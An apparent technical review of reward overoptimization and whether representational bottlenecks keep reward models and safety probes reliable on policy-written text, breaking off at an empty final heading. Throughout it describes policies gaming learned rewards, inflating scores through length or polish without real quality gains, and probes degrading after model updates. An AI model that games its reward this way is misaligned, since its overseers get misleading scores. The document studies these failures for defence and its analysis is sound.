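# Do representational bottlenecks keep reward models and probes reliable on text written by the policy?

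## How learned rewards meet text they were not trained on

Developers often train a language model, called the *policy*, against a learned reward. People or another AI system first judge a set of texts, the *labelled set*, and a separate reward model learns to predict the judgements. The policy then writes new text, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the policy so that its next texts score higher. The reward model learned from the labelled set but has to score the policy's own writing, or *on-policy text*, which changes with every update. This difference between the texts a model learned from and the texts it must handle is called a *distribution shift*.

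One proposed protection, a *representational bottleneck*, restricts the information inside a model that can reach the score, for example to a few dimensions, a few learned features or a compressed code. Proponents hope that the remaining information will still track quality when the text changes. Whether it does depends a good deal on how scorers without a bottleneck fail.

### How a model turns text into a score

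A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines models whose layers each produce between 3,584 and 5,120 activations per token. Here, $h(x)$ denotes the list of activations that one layer produces on a text $x$, usually at the last token.

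A *reward model* is a language model with a small addition, a "scalar head" that multiplies the last layer's activations by a list of weights and adds up the result to give one number. It usually learns from pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt $x$ and picks the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links such choices to scores:

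$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled set, which pushes the score of each preferred response above the score of the rejected one. The probabilities and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change neither.

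A *probe* is simpler than a reward model. It predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from an existing model's activations $h(x)$ by computing $w \cdot h(x) + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is an offset. As Tsatsos points out, such a score depends only on the component of $h(x)$ along $w$, so changes at right angles to $w$, however large, do not affect it. The reward model's last step has the same form, but reward model training normally adjusts the whole network, including the activations. Training a linear probe leaves the activations unchanged and fits only $w$ and $b$, for which a few hundred labeled examples can be enough. The term *scorer* refers to both where the difference does not matter.

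### One round of training

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the usual training loop in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the average score of the other responses to that prompt. An update makes the above-average responses more probable and the below-average responses less probable. The updated policy writes the next round of responses, and the unchanged reward model scores them.

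Most recipes also hold the policy near its starting point. They subtract a *KL penalty*, so that the quantity the policy maximises becomes

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from those of the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

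*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, includes a round of reinforcement learning against a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. One of the prompt collections its developers considered had the widest average score gap between good and bad responses, but the reward model had trouble scoring the policy's own responses to those prompts consistently.

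### What changes between the labelled set and the policy's text

Three things can change as the loop runs, and a bottleneck might help with one while doing nothing for another.

The text changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, defines the resulting *generalization gap* as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the text that supplied its comparisons and how well it does on the optimised policy's text. One might expect more labels to close the gap. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why they need not. Suppose that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Fitting is then a compromise, and it favours accuracy on the kinds of text that are common in the data. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the best compromise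 for the starting policy's text and $\theta^*$ the best for the current policy's. With $L_{\text{now}}$ as the expected loss on current text,

$$L_{\text{now}}(\theta^\circ) \geq L_{\text{now}}(\theta^*),$$

and equality generally fails once the policy has moved. Unlimited labels on the starting policy's text lead to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target. The argument leans on its premise that the model family is too poor to contain the truth, and that premise matters here, because a bottleneck makes the family poorer still.

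Ackermann and colleagues improve the reward model's fit to the current policy's text by reweighting the old comparisons. They weight each pair of responses by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy. This needs no new labels, and it produced better policies than standard methods on a summarization task and a chatbot task. But their error bound grows with the largest weight, so the guarantee weakens as the policy moves into text that the starting policy rarely wrote.

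Measurements suggest that a change in the text alone can make a scorer much less reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers (scorers that judge whether an answer is correct), cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

The activations can also change, even on identical text, when a probe reads the policy being trained. Each update alters $h$, while $w$ and $b$ stay fixed. An ordinary reward model does not have this problem because it is a separate network with fixed weights. Neither does a probe on a frozen copy of the starting model, since the developer runs the policy's text through that copy.

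This matters much more in some experiments than in others. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four safety-related properties, updated the underlying models and tested the probes again. The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43–54% of cases, while quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) did so in only 1–3%. Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between base models and their successors, but the old probes' AUROC on the same prompt set changed by no more than 0.03. Part of the turn was into directions along which the prompts hardly differ, so it had little effect on the probes' AUROC.

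Neither experiment updated a model by reinforcement learning alone. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that reinforcement-learning checkpoints barely differed from their base models. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, did find a change during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. They used a probe to predict which item a prompt had paired with which name. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. So about half of the drop came from the fixed probe no longer matching the activations.

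A probe is easy to repair when its only problem is a mismatch with the model's current activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes on small models decayed to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) from new activations to old restored them in all nine cases without any labels. Duan had the same success with realignment. None of these experiments trained the model on the probe's own score, which would put direct pressure on the activations the probe reads.

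The remaining change is selection. Training does not move the policy to a random new place. It moves the policy towards responses with high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a toy case. Let the score be true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Among responses that score $s$ points above average, true quality exceeds its own average by

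$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If true quality and the scorer's error have equal variance, on average half of the apparent gain from selection is error. A scorer that is unbiased across all responses can still overrate the selected ones.

In the toy case, though, true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in quality mostly to a different cause, failure outside the training distribution. Their example is length. If longer answers were always better in the labelled set, the reward model may keep raising the score as answers get longer, and training will lengthen answers well past the point where length helps. Length is then a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the labels but is not the quality the developer wants to reward. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that brought information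 bottlenecks to reward models, also treats reliance on spurious features as a primary cause of the problem.

A scorer's accuracy on a sample of new on-policy text measures how well it handles text unlike its training data, but that accuracy may not last after the policy has been trained for thousands of steps to raise its score.

### Measuring the damage with a gold model

Detecting a fall in quality while scores rise requires a trusted standard, and human judgement of every intermediate policy is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score is the *gold reward*. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. A smaller model's score is the *proxy reward*. They then optimised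 a policy against the proxy reward and tracked both rewards.

The proxy reward went up throughout. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. This is *reward overoptimization*: continued training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward declines. With distance defined as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, two formulas fitted the gold curves, one for each method of optimisation:

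$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ gives the early rate of improvement and $\beta$ gives how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The best-of-$n$ gain falls back to zero at twice its peak distance. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so policies could be optimized against them further before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

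*Best-of-$n$* sampling draws $n$ responses from the starting policy, scores them and keeps the top one, without changing the policy's weights. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is known exactly, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for a thousand samples and only 10 for sixty thousand. Every response it returns is one that the starting policy wrote. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and each step begins from the policy that the last one produced, so it can lead to text that the starting policy would almost never write. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ both to improve and to overoptimize. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

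The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given distance from the initial policy but did not measurably increase gold reward, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Best-of-$n$ selection tests a scorer only on familiar texts, which makes it a milder test than reinforcement learning. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicts best-of-$n$ results, but reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds another factor, the spread of scores that a reward model gives to the policy's responses. When the scores are all about equal, they provide little signal for training.

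### What later work has changed

The models of 2022 are long out of date, but the design has lasted. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and supplied the rule for data that the original lacked. The achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. Data and optimisation thus cap each other, and the cap on data is severe: if gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold reward when labels were noiseless. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and trained no policy, so their law describes selection without the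 drift into new text.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing with judges that write out a verdict on two stories instead of giving each a number. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold model, a stand-in for human readers. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold model rated the policy higher when its judge answered at once. One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 that a policy reached under the same judge without any special training. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody checked it against people on the stories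 that the trained policies wrote.

However, a learned reward can remain reliable as the policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and checked all 25,600 of the policy's responses in each run against an answer key. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat during training. The policy was small, at 1.7 billion parameters, and its answers could be marked right or wrong with a key, unlike the quality of a story.

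## Kinds of bottleneck and the argument that they protect

Researchers have restricted scorers in at least four ways. All of them limit what the score can depend on, but they differ in what determines which information is kept: the spread of the activations, the labels, a penalty during training, or a person with a list of known faults.

### Four restrictions

The simplest is projection onto a fixed subspace. Let $h$ hold the $d$ activations for a text, and let $P$ be a matrix with $k$ rows, each a direction of length one at right angles to the others. The score is

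$$r = v \cdot Ph,$$

so only the $k$ numbers in $Ph$ reach the weights $v$. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, supply a $P$ without any labels. *MotionMEM* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, gives a typical recipe for probes: rescale every activation to the same variance, keep the first 64 principal components and fit a linear classifier to those. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) uses the same device in reinforcement learning, with a fixed projection between an agent's encoder and the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate values.

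Selection of sparse features starts from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites $h$ as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature, or *latent*, has a strength $z_j(h)$, which is zero on most texts. A *k-sparse probe* may use only a set $S$ of at most $k$ latents:

$$r = b + \sum_{j \in S} v_j\, z_j(h), \qquad |S| \le k.$$

A k-sparse probe uses the labels to select $S$, the set of features it keeps. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which applied k-sparse probes to individual neurons, describes several ways to pick $S$. One ranks features by the difference between their averages on positive and negative examples. Another repeatedly refits the probe, each time keeping only the features with the largest weights. An exact search for the best set is feasible only when $k$ is small. The probe's sparsity is separate from the autoencoder's, which limits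 how many latents are active on one text but not how many a score can draw on across all texts.

A noisy compressed code limits the amount of information and leaves training to decide what to spend it on. The network turns a text $x$ into a list of means $\mu(x)$ and noise levels $\sigma(x)$, draws random noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, and computes the score from the result:

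$$s = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \varepsilon, \qquad r = g(s),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Miao and colleagues build their reward model this way, with a penalty that pushes the code towards pure noise unless it helps to predict preferences. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps the construction and draws separate noise for the preferred and rejected responses. The noise does the restricting. If an entry's mean varies across texts with the same variance as its noise, that entry can carry at most half a bit about the text. Two bits require a variance fifteen times that of the noise.

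The remaining kind, removal of named directions, needs somebody to name a fault first, such as a preference for long answers. With $p$ as a direction of length one that represents the fault, the score becomes

$$r = w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big).$$

In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues compute $p$ as the difference between two average activations. For length, they subtract the average for concise correct answers to school mathematics questions from the average for verbose correct answers to the same questions. *LEACE* (2023) instead derives a formula for the smallest change to the activations that removes their covariance with the named concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that when the concept has only two values, the formula removes at most one direction (after a rescaling that makes the activations uncorrelated and equally variable) and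 leaves the rest unchanged. Even the erased concept can leave traces, because two groups with equal averages can still differ enough for a linear score to rank members of one above members of the other more often than chance.

Some methods combine these approaches. *SteerRM* (2026) finds SAE latents tied to style by comparing paired responses, then suppresses them when the reward model scores a text. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on the hard portion of RM-Bench, where the better response has the plainer style.

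### What a bottleneck changes in a linear score

Computing a linear head's score from fewer dimensions does not give it fewer ways to go wrong, because the score already depends on only one direction in the activations, $w$. If new text shifts the average activations by $\Delta$, the average score changes by $w \cdot \Delta$. For a head on 4,096 activations, changes along 4,095 independent directions have no effect on the score, even without a bottleneck.

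A linear score still depends on only one direction of $h$ after $h$ is projected onto 64 dimensions. Because $v \cdot Ph = (P^\top v) \cdot h$, the projected score is an ordinary linear score with weights $w = P^\top v$, which must be a linear combination of the rows of $P$. The bottleneck therefore matters only because it restricts which $w$ training can choose. It helps when this restriction forces training away from a $w$ that lines up with $\Delta$ and hurts when it forces training towards one.

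Projecting onto a random 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space keeps about an eighth of the length of any given vector. This shrinks the shift $\Delta$ by a factor of about eight, but it shrinks the difference between good and bad answers by the same factor. To separate the answers as widely as before, $v$ has to grow roughly eightfold, which restores the sensitivity to $\Delta$. A subspace therefore protects against the shift only if it shrinks $\Delta$ more than it shrinks the difference between good and bad answers.

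Removing named directions also amounts to a change in $w$. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, leave the activations alone and edit the reward head. They collect pairs in which a reward model prefers a response with a planted fault to a sound one, and average the differences in activations for each kind of fault. With the resulting directions, made perpendicular, as the columns of $U$, the edit is

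$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\, UU^\top w.$$

The edit multiplies the head's weight along those directions by $1-\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 1$ the head ignores them completely. But the best values on development examples, one for each of eight reward models, ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. At values above 1, the information still reaches the score with its sign reversed. For example, $\alpha = 2.5$ turns a reward of 1 for the fault into a penalty of 1.5. The edits raised the share of targeted pairs that each model ranked correctly by 15 to 36 points, but some of that gain may come from the penalty rather than a bottleneck.

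Finding a feature that tracks an attribute also doesn't identify the direction to remove. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) train an SAE-style encoder with one coordinate for each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user). Editing the head along a coordinate's own dictionary direction raised accuracy by about half a point on three benchmarks, while editing it along the direction in which activations vary together with that coordinate raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

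Sparse latents and noisy codes do not reduce to a single $w$, because both involve nonlinear steps. But a k-sparse score is linear as long as the same latents stay active, with a $w$ built from at most $k$ of the encoder's directions. This $w$ changes when other latents become active, so the same reasoning applies to each text separately.

Reward model training usually adjusts the whole network, so a fixed projection near the output restricts very little. The network can learn to encode any information it uses, including length, in the directions that the projection keeps. Because the output is one number, a single direction could in principle be enough. Fixed projections therefore restrict the model mainly when the activations are frozen. A noisy code does not rely on freezing, because its penalty applies to whatever information the network puts into the code.

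### Methods that resemble bottlenecks

Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda \|w\|^2$ to the training loss. The model can still use any direction, though putting weight on it increases the penalty, whereas a projection removes some directions entirely. *MotionMEM* uses both methods by restricting its probes to the 64 components and applying weight decay to the weights on those components.

Low-rank weight updates, an efficient way to fine-tune large models, replace a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. This limits how training can change the network without limiting what information the network passes on, because the original $W$ remains and $h$ keeps all its dimensions.

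A frozen backbone fixes how text turns into activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a policy to write tasks and rewards it with the score of a probe on a frozen reference model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) does the same to train a model to correct its factual errors. The policy can't change how the frozen model turns text into activations, but it can still write text that gets an undeserved score. A linear probe on a frozen model can also put weight on all $d$ activations.

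### The argument for protection

Prasad and colleagues argue for restricting what a reward model can express. Limited data are consistent with many scoring rules, some of which generalise badly and make reward hacking more likely. A highly expressive reward model can learn any of these rules, while a very simple probe can express far fewer. Miao and colleagues make a stronger claim for their compressed code, which they expect to keep only the features that reflect human preferences.

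Having fewer rules to choose from is not enough, since the rules left over may be bad ones. To get from a restriction to a reliable score, the argument needs three premises:

1. The scorer's errors on the policy's text come from spurious features.
2. A restriction chosen on the labelled set drops those features and keeps the signal.
3. The policy cannot raise the features that remain without raising quality.

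Together they imply that training the policy on the score will improve its text. The first two alone would support only better accuracy on unfamiliar text.

### Errors that do not come from spurious features

Answer length is the standard example supporting the claim about spurious features, and a good one. Gao and colleagues add a variant in which informativeness makes answers both longer and better. Length then predicts quality, even though making an answer longer doesn't improve it. A scorer that ignored length would avoid the error of rewarding length itself.

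But a scorer can also fail because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models people who value $L$ attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the agent can always gain by moving resources to an attribute that counts. A bottleneck that discards a real part of quality produces this kind of objective. How far the theorem applies to text depends on whether the attributes compete. Completeness competes with brevity, for example, but politeness and accuracy mostly don't compete.

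Keeping every relevant attribute does not rule out failure either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and gives the agent all the attributes that people care about. It derives conditions under which an objective can still be catastrophic because it combines those attributes in the wrong way.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study what ought to be the best possible case for a bottleneck. In their model the true reward depends on one hidden direction $\theta^*$ and on nothing else:

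$$r^*(x) = \sigma^*(\theta^* \cdot x).$$

A scorer that has found $\theta^*$ has no spurious feature left to drop. It must still learn the curve $\sigma^*$, and the policy magnifies its mistakes. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal trained policy writes each text with probability

$$\pi_\beta(x) \propto e^{r(x)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training. The exponential is why a small average error on the starting policy's text does not guarantee a good trained policy. Suppose one text in a million gets a score 7 points too high, all other texts score the same, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factor $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, so that one text rises to about 55% of the policy's output. Its contribution to the scorer's mean squared error beforehand was 0.00005.

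### Noise, spurious correlations and signal

The claim that the labelled set can guide the choice of restriction has more to it, because restrictions do solve a real problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, sort what a probe can learn into three types of pattern:

| Pattern | Predicts labels on training texts | Predicts labels on held-out texts from the same source | Predicts labels on new kinds of text |
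|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | yes | no | no |
| Spurious correlation | yes | yes | no |
| True signal | yes | yes | yes |

A probe overfits when it learns noise in its training data. With 500 labelled texts and 4,096 activations, a linear probe can nearly always fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly. A probe limited to 20 latents generally cannot, so it is less likely to learn coincidences, and its accuracy on held-out texts may well be higher. More labels would have the same effect without a bottleneck.

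Spurious correlations remain after all of this because they predict held-out labels just as the true signal does. The two rows are identical in the columns that a developer can check with the labelled set. A developer who picks the number of latents, the subspace or the strength of compression by held-out accuracy therefore cannot favour signal over spurious correlation. Miao and colleagues argue that discarding irrelevant detail prevents overfitting and thereby helps the reward model cope with the policy's changing text, but they do not establish that preventing overfitting has this effect. If length predicts the labels, it counts as relevant, and training a code to predict the labels favours keeping it.

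So the argument needs a further reason to expect signal to fit through a bottleneck more easily than spurious correlations do. For example, Smith and colleagues expected harmful intent in a request to be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, each with its own latent. A sparse probe would find these latents, while a dense one would fit many faint correlations. After their sparse probes transferred worse than dense ones, they noted that spurious patterns may have latents that are just as good. This seems likely to be true in general, since a text's length is a much simpler property than its quality.

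The editing experiments give some direct evidence that the harmful feature varies with the text, and that a labelled set is sometimes a poor guide to which feature to edit. For *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues compared two ways to pick a single edit. One took the edit that performed best on the labelled data and applied it everywhere. The other picked an edit for each new dataset from its responses and scores, without preference labels. On JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of superficial biases, the fixed choice raised accuracy by 1.0 point and the flexible one by 6.0. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the fixed choice did slightly better, 6.6 against 6.2.

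The flexible choice did better on a third benchmark in that comparison, Arena-StyleConflict, by 15.7 points to 10.1, but this result deserves less weight. People preferred the shorter response in all 1,000 of its pairs, so a scorer could get every pair right by always choosing the shorter response. A gain there could therefore mean that the scorer has stopped favouring longer responses or that it has started favouring shorter ones. The second is a real risk. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated their data against length bias, marked down correct answers for being verbose.

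Selection also assumes that the signal can be separated from the spurious feature, which no choice of $w$ can do when the two share a direction. Some faults can be separated. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, expressed uncertainty and answer position together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. With sycophancy, however, they could not reduce the reward for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion without also reducing the reward for agreeing with a right one or causing some other problem.

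*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tries to justify the separation instead of assuming it. An encoder splits the hidden variables behind a text into those linked to bias and those free of it, and a reward model then trains only on the bias-free ones. The guarantees are identifiability results, which give conditions under which the data determine the hidden variables. The argument depends on these conditions, which are assumptions about how the data arose. If they hold for real preference data, there is a principled reason why a restriction can keep the signal.

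### Gaming and improvement

Even if a restriction keeps only features that track quality on every kind of text tried so far, a policy in training may find a way to raise those features without changing quality. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) analyses the same problem for people who adapt to a decision rule. In its example, a company screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who respond by contributing more become better engineers if contributing builds skill, but if skill merely leads people to contribute, their response changes only the company's prediction. Past records can show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

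They measure the difference by the change in true quality $Y$ once people have adapted to the rule $f$:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ after adapting to } f\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y\,].$$

The rule rewards improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise. Miller and colleagues then prove that designing rules with $I(f) > 0$ is at least as hard as causal discovery, because any general procedure for doing so could also be used to work out which variables cause which. Choosing a bottleneck for its correlation with labels does not identify those causes, so if the remaining features happen to resist gaming, their correlation with the labels does not explain why.

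To fix this, a scorer does not need to keep only the causes of quality. In another example from the same paper, effort raises quality, quality shows up in a test result, and the rule uses only the test result, which causes nothing. If raising effort and the result together is easier than raising the result alone, people will put in the effort and quality will improve. Whether a feature is safe to reward depends on which changes are easiest for whoever is responding. For a policy, the easiest changes are presumably those that training can reach in a few small updates, and restricting the scorer does not make honest improvement one of them.

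### A worked example

Two features are enough to show how these points interact. Let quality $q$ have variance 1 across the labelled texts. The scorer has access to

$$a = q + \text{noise of variance } 1, \qquad b = q + \text{noise of variance } 0.25.$$

In this example, $a$ represents a crude check of the facts and $b$ represents polish, which happens to correlate closely with quality in this labelled set. We fit each permitted score to $q$ by least squares, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in quality that the score explains on labelled text. The policy then learns to raise $b$ by 3 while $q$ and $a$ stay the same, so any increase in the score is a false gain. The last column of the table shows the reverse case, in which the policy raises $a$ by 3 and leaves $b$ and $q$ unchanged.

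| What the scorer may use | Fitted score | $R^2$ | False gain if $b$ rises | False gain if $a$ rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | $a/6 + 2b/3$ | 0.83 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Best single feature | $0.8b$ | 0.80 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Top principal component | $0.42a + 0.29b$ | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.27 |
| Feature $a$ alone | $a/2$ | 0.50 | 0 | 1.5 |

When the policy exploits polish, selecting the best single feature works worse than no restriction, because it puts all the weight on $b$. Ranking features by their average difference between good and bad texts would not reliably avoid this. That difference is the same for $a$ and $b$, so the choice between them would depend on random variation in the sample.

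The top principal component cuts the false gain by more than half because it gives more weight to feature $a$, which varies more. That extra variance is noise and has nothing to do with quality. If the developer first rescales both features to equal variance, as the *MotionMEM* recipe does, $R^2$ becomes 0.79 and the false gain rises back to 1.3, so a change of units removes much of the protection.

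With an ideal noisy code, $b$ counts four times as much as $a$, however strong the compression. If the distributions are normal, the combination $a/6 + 2b/3$ contains all the information that $a$ and $b$ give about $q$, so the code keeps that combination and adds noise to it. Weight decay, by contrast, makes $b$'s weight $(1+\lambda)/(0.25+\lambda)$ times $a$'s. This ratio falls from 4 towards 1 as $\lambda$ grows, so $a$ never outweighs $b$.

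Only the score that uses $a$ alone gives no false gain when polish rises, but it is the least accurate on the labelled set, so a developer comparing the four scores on held-out labels would reject it first. In the last column, it is the worst choice and the best single feature is the safest. The labelled data are the same for both columns, which differ only in which feature the policy learns to raise.

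The kind of optimisation matters as well. Suppose training only reweighted the texts that the starting policy already writes, by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$. With normal distributions, each of these scores would rise by $R^2/\beta$ and true quality would rise by the same amount, so there would be no false gain and the most accurate scorer would produce the best policy. False gain appears when the policy produces polish without the quality that used to accompany it. The ranking of the four scorers by accuracy on reweighted text can therefore be very different from their ranking by reliability under training.

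A developer who suspects polish could name it and remove it, but the result depends heavily on how they find the direction to remove. Comparing polished with unpolished texts from the labelled set gives a direction that includes quality, since polished texts are better on average there. Removing everything that varies with $b$, as the *LEACE* formula would, leaves only $a - 0.8b$, with an $R^2$ of 0.03. Comparing plain and polished versions of the same answer gives a direction for polish alone, and removing it leaves $a$, with an $R^2$ of 0.50. Fein and colleagues aim for this second kind of direction when they correct for length, using pairs in which both answers are correct and only the wording grows. Such pairs show what happens to quality when one feature changes by itself, which the preference labels do not show.

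## What domain adaptation research says about discarding features

*Domain adaptation* is the study of classifiers trained on one kind of data, the *source domain*, and used on another, the *target domain*. For a scorer, the labelled set is the source and on-policy text is the target. Research in this field shows that discarding features can make the two domains look alike without making a classifier more accurate on the target.

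### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that many later methods build on. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target examples that a classifier $h$ gets wrong. An example can be a single text with a label or a pair of responses with the better one marked. Apart from a correction for finite samples, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

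$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is easy to estimate with held-out labels.

The *divergence* $d(S,T)$ measures how different the domains look to the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of these classifiers, between how often the two disagree on source examples and how often they disagree on target examples. Estimating it requires text from both domains but no labels, and a policy can write as much text as a developer wants. Researchers approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source from target. The better that classifier does, the larger the divergence.

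The *best joint error* is the lowest total error that any one classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach across the two domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\big].$$

When $\lambda$ is large, no available rule suits both domains. Measuring it takes labels from the target, which the developer usually lacks.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these errors gives the bound.

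A bottleneck makes $\mathcal{H}$ smaller. This can't increase the divergence, because fewer pairs of classifiers are left to disagree, but it also can't reduce the best joint error $\lambda$, because fewer classifiers are left to achieve it. In the extreme case, $\mathcal{H}$ contains only classifiers that ignore their input. The divergence is then zero, but if half the examples in each domain are positive, $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

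A less extreme bottleneck might keep only the information about which of two responses is longer. Suppose the longer response is better in 80% of labelled pairs but in only 30% of on-policy pairs. If the responses appear in random order, the longer one comes first half the time in both domains, so the divergence is zero. A model trained on the labelled pairs learns to prefer the longer response, and its error is 0.2 on those pairs and 0.7 on the on-policy pairs. The best joint error is 0.9, but a developer without target labels would know only the source error of 0.2 and the divergence of zero, which both look excellent.

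The bound applies to one target at a time, and each policy update creates a new target with its own divergence and joint error. It also counts mistakes without regard to their size, even though a single badly overrated text can come to dominate a policy's output.

### A perfect match that fails

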